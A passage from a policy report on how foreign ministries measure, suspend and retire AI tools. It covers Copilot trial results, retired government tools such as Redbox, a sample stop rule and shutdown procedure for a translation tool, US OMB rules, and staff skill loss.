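| Summarising research or reports | 1.6 h | 0.8 h | 12:37, score 4.0 | 41:34, score 2.5 |
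| Data analysis | 2.0 h | 0.6 h | 25:01, score 1.5 | 20:33, score 2.7 |
| Presentations | 0.8 h | 0 h | 10:47, score 1.5 | 18:30, score 5.0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 h | 0.2 h | 7:30, score 4.3 | 7:43, score 4.0 |

So few people were observed that one slow analyst could change a row's figures, so the observed times are only a check on the diaries. They support the claim about summaries but contradict the one about data analysis, where Copilot users took longer and produced worse work. A ministry that had looked only at the uncorrected diaries would have considered data analysis one of the tool's best uses.

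The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any difference. Some users spent the saved time on more valuable work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunch. Walks benefit the staff who take them, but a ministry that bought the tool to clear a backlog hasn't achieved its aim.

Legal and policy staff found Copilot less useful than communications or human resources staff did, because legal and policy work depends on context and exact wording. Diplomats' work is probably more like the lawyers'. But neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than other users, and one employee with a hearing disability could relax in meetings because Copilot kept a record. A ministry could reasonably end general access to such a tool but keep it for people who depend on it.

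Morrall (2025), in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, had promised a cost-benefit analysis as the last step of the evaluation, but the published version leaves the question of whether Copilot was worth its price to further work. The evaluation therefore isn't proof that Copilot failed.

Britain's foreign ministry took part in a larger trial in which the government gave Copilot to 20,000 employees, according to the UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*). That is about 2.2 hours a week, or 5.4% of a 40-hour week. StateChat's users report saving two hours a week. The similar figures may mean that such tools save roughly this much time, or that people tend to give similar answers to this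 kind of question.

### Which tools have governments ended, and why?

Governments have ended several AI tools in public, though seldom because someone measured the results and found them too poor.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, dropped one under legal pressure. From 2015 it used a simple scoring algorithm that sorted visa applicants into green, amber and red, partly by nationality, and officials examined the red group more closely. A migrants' rights charity, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, and the campaign group Foxglove challenged it in court as discriminatory. In August 2020, before a hearing, the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool and redesign the process, without accepting the allegations. No judge ever ruled on it, so the case shows a tool ended over alleged unlawfulness. It doesn't show whether the tool sorted applications accurately, and greater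 accuracy wouldn't have answered the objection. (The Dutch foreign ministry kept a similar system against the advice of its own data protection officer.)

The British government closed Redbox mainly because better products had become available. It had built the assistant to search official papers and summarise them into briefings, and ultimately wanted to give every civil servant access, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far* reports that thousands of officials used it at its peak. The Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* describes a letter announcing the closure of Redbox and three other pilots. The letter called the pilots successful and said that several were "now superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". The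 government also wanted to concentrate on a few larger projects for the public. Either reason could be enough to close Redbox, regardless of how much time it saved.

The central team retired the Redbox code in December 2025, but the Department for Business and Trade kept its own copy, which it had been adapting for two years. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, explain that this version had diverged to suit officials who handle sensitive material, and that the department renamed it. The department could keep its version because the central team had published the code. Both decisions may have been right, since a tool that is second-best for most of the government can still be the best one for a particular office.

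No foreign ministry appears to have announced that it retired an AI tool because it didn't work. The nearest case is FAMsearch, the State Department's tool for questions about its rulebook, but it was merged into StateChat and is still in use. StateChat also stayed in use when its model changed from Claude to GPT-4.1. OpenAI's withdrawal of its error-prone detector for AI-written text is a clearer example of retiring a tool because it failed.

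Ministries may have ended failed pilots without announcing it, as most organisations do. US inventories of AI uses could reveal some of these. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that agencies can list a use as "retired". But it combines retired uses with those still in testing or operation in a single group of 123, so readers can't tell how many were retired. If ministries published why they ended each pilot, others could avoid paying to repeat it.

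### A stop rule for a translation tool

Suppose a ministry introduces a tool that translates incoming letters from other governments into English. Before anyone uses it, the ministry could agree a rule like this:

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Halve the staff time per page without adding serious errors. |
| Baseline | For three months before the launch, human translation took 60 minutes a page, and 2% of passages had a serious error, meaning one that changes a fact, a condition or a commitment. |
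| Measure | Each quarter, two linguists check 200 random passages per language against the original. Staff also record the time for a sample of pages, including checking and correction. |
| Suspend at once | Ten or more serious errors in 200 passages, or one mistranslated commitment that the government has acted on. |
| End | Staff time above 45 minutes a page at two reviews in a row, or a suspended tool that still fails after 90 days. |
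| Review date | The first Monday of each quarter. Permission to use the tool expires after 18 months unless somebody renews it in writing. |
| Decision-maker | The head of the language service can suspend the tool alone. The ministry's deputy head decides whether to restart or end it. The project team gives evidence but has no vote. |

The threshold of ten serious errors allows for chance variation. If the tool's true error rate is 2%, the same as the human rate, a sample of 200 will contain four serious errors on average, and ten or more less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is 8%, the sample will contain ten or more about 96% of the time. A tool with a 5% error rate has a roughly even chance of passing, so the linguists should take a larger sample if the count is close to ten.

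The ministry has to sample each language separately because a good overall result can hide a poor result in one part, as it can in the regression test of 200 tasks. With separate samples, the ministry can suspend the tool for Arabic, for example, and keep using it for French.

The expiry date means that anyone who wants to keep the tool has to produce the measurements, whereas otherwise it would stay in use until someone dared to complain. The powers to suspend and restart the tool differ for a similar reason. One person can order a suspension because a mistaken one only slows translation for a few weeks, but restarting a tool that has already failed should require a second opinion from someone who didn't build it.

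A stopping rule can still be wrong. After six months, the ministry may find that officers value the tool for translating letters that nobody translated before, a benefit that minutes per page don't measure. The ministry should be able to change the rule, but only before the next results come in and with a written reason. Otherwise it will end up setting the threshold to match the tool's performance.

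### What US rules require

US agencies already have a stop rule of a kind for their riskiest uses of AI. Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to GAO's summary of the main duties, an agency must complete an impact assessment before deploying such AI and follow minimum practices for managing the risk. These include testing before deployment, continuous monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

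The memo gave agencies a year to put the practices in place. An agency must have a plan to discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't perform well enough, and if it can't reduce the risks properly, it must safely stop using the AI. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement on the basis of a written risk assessment. The agency must then report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and publish a summary. The chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI, which gives the officer a reason to want the tool to continue.

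At the State Department, a tool that helped decide who gets a visa would probably be high-impact, but one that drafted cables or summarised the press probably wouldn't. The memo doesn't cover national security systems. It also doesn't require an agency to stop using a tool that is safe but useless. A chatbot that wasted an hour of every diplomat's week could comply with all the minimum practices. A ministry can follow the memo's principle and stop using tools that lack safeguards, but it has to add its own test of whether a tool is worth having.

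### How to switch a tool off

Suppose the translation tool fails its review, with 12 serious errors in 200 Arabic passages. The ministry could stop it in this order:

1. Suspend access. An administrator turns off Arabic translation for everyone, including the morning press digest, which sends articles to the same tool automatically. A list of every system that uses the tool, made in advance, prevents surprises here.
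2. Revoke permissions. The administrator cancels the tool's keys and tokens for the mail system and the archive. If the tool is an agent, this comes first, because an agent can go on acting after the chat window has disappeared.
3. Preserve records. Staff stop the automatic deletion of the relevant log entries and export the prompts, settings and test results before the supplier closes the account.
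4. Tell users. The message says what went wrong, since when, and what to do instead. "Temporarily unavailable" isn't enough, because officers need to know that last month's translations may be wrong.
5. Check earlier work. If the tool has translated 6,000 Arabic passages since its last good review, about 360 of them probably contain a serious error (6% of 6,000). Linguists begin with the letters the government has already answered.
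6. Return to the fallback. The language service takes over, with an agreed order of priority.

The fifth step, which is easy to forget and may be the most important, is that the ministry should correct or flag the tool's past errors in the archive. Switching off the tool prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in the files, where a later search can bring them into a new brief. Once the deputy head has decided to end the use permanently, the ministry can have the supplier delete its data and can mark the tool as retired in any public register.

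The fallback needs enough people to do the tool's work. Suppose the tool handled 400 pages a week, a linguist can translate 40, and the ministry has cut its Arabic section from ten linguists to four. Those four can translate 160 pages a week, so they would start with formal notes and treaty texts and leave the press digest for later. A ministry that wants to save money by cutting the section should count the cost of security-cleared outside translators, or accept that stopping the tool will create a backlog.

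The ministry should also write down how staff did the work before the tool, while people still remember. Britain asks departments to include this in its register of algorithms. The Department for Business and Trade's entry for Redbox, *DBT*, describes the previous process, which was largely manual. An entry like that is a start, but an officer who has to go back to manual work needs the templates, contacts and steps.

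### Can staff still do the work?

People lose skills they don't use. Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of skill loss in 1998 and found that performance fell by 1.4 standard deviations, a very large drop, after more than a year without practice. Performance fell more on mental tasks and tasks that require accuracy than on physical ones. Drafting a cable or translating a treaty clause is a mental task that requires accuracy.

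A study of airline pilots fits this pattern. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without the map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. A diplomat working without a familiar AI tool might similarly still write fluent sentences but forget to ask which of the minister's remarks was new.

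The decline can be quick. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four centres in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients or doctors at random, so part of the fall may have another cause, such as a heavier workload.

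Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for diplomats. A ministry can make its own by running drills in which an embassy's political section drafts its cables without AI one day a quarter. An experienced officer from another section then compares them with earlier cables, without knowing which are which. The ministry records how long the work took and which facts or caveats went missing.

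A drill in which officers work without the tool four days a year would use up little of the time it saves. If 300 officers each save two hours a week with the tool, the ministry loses about 120 hours for each day without it, or 480 of the more than 31,000 hours saved each year. Four days a year probably aren't enough practice to keep a skill, though, and there is little evidence on how much would be enough for this kind of work. The drill is mostly useful for finding out who has lost the skill or never had it. Junior officers need more than a drill because they haven't learned the skill yet. A ministry could have them write their first fifty cables from raw notes before it gives them the drafting tool.
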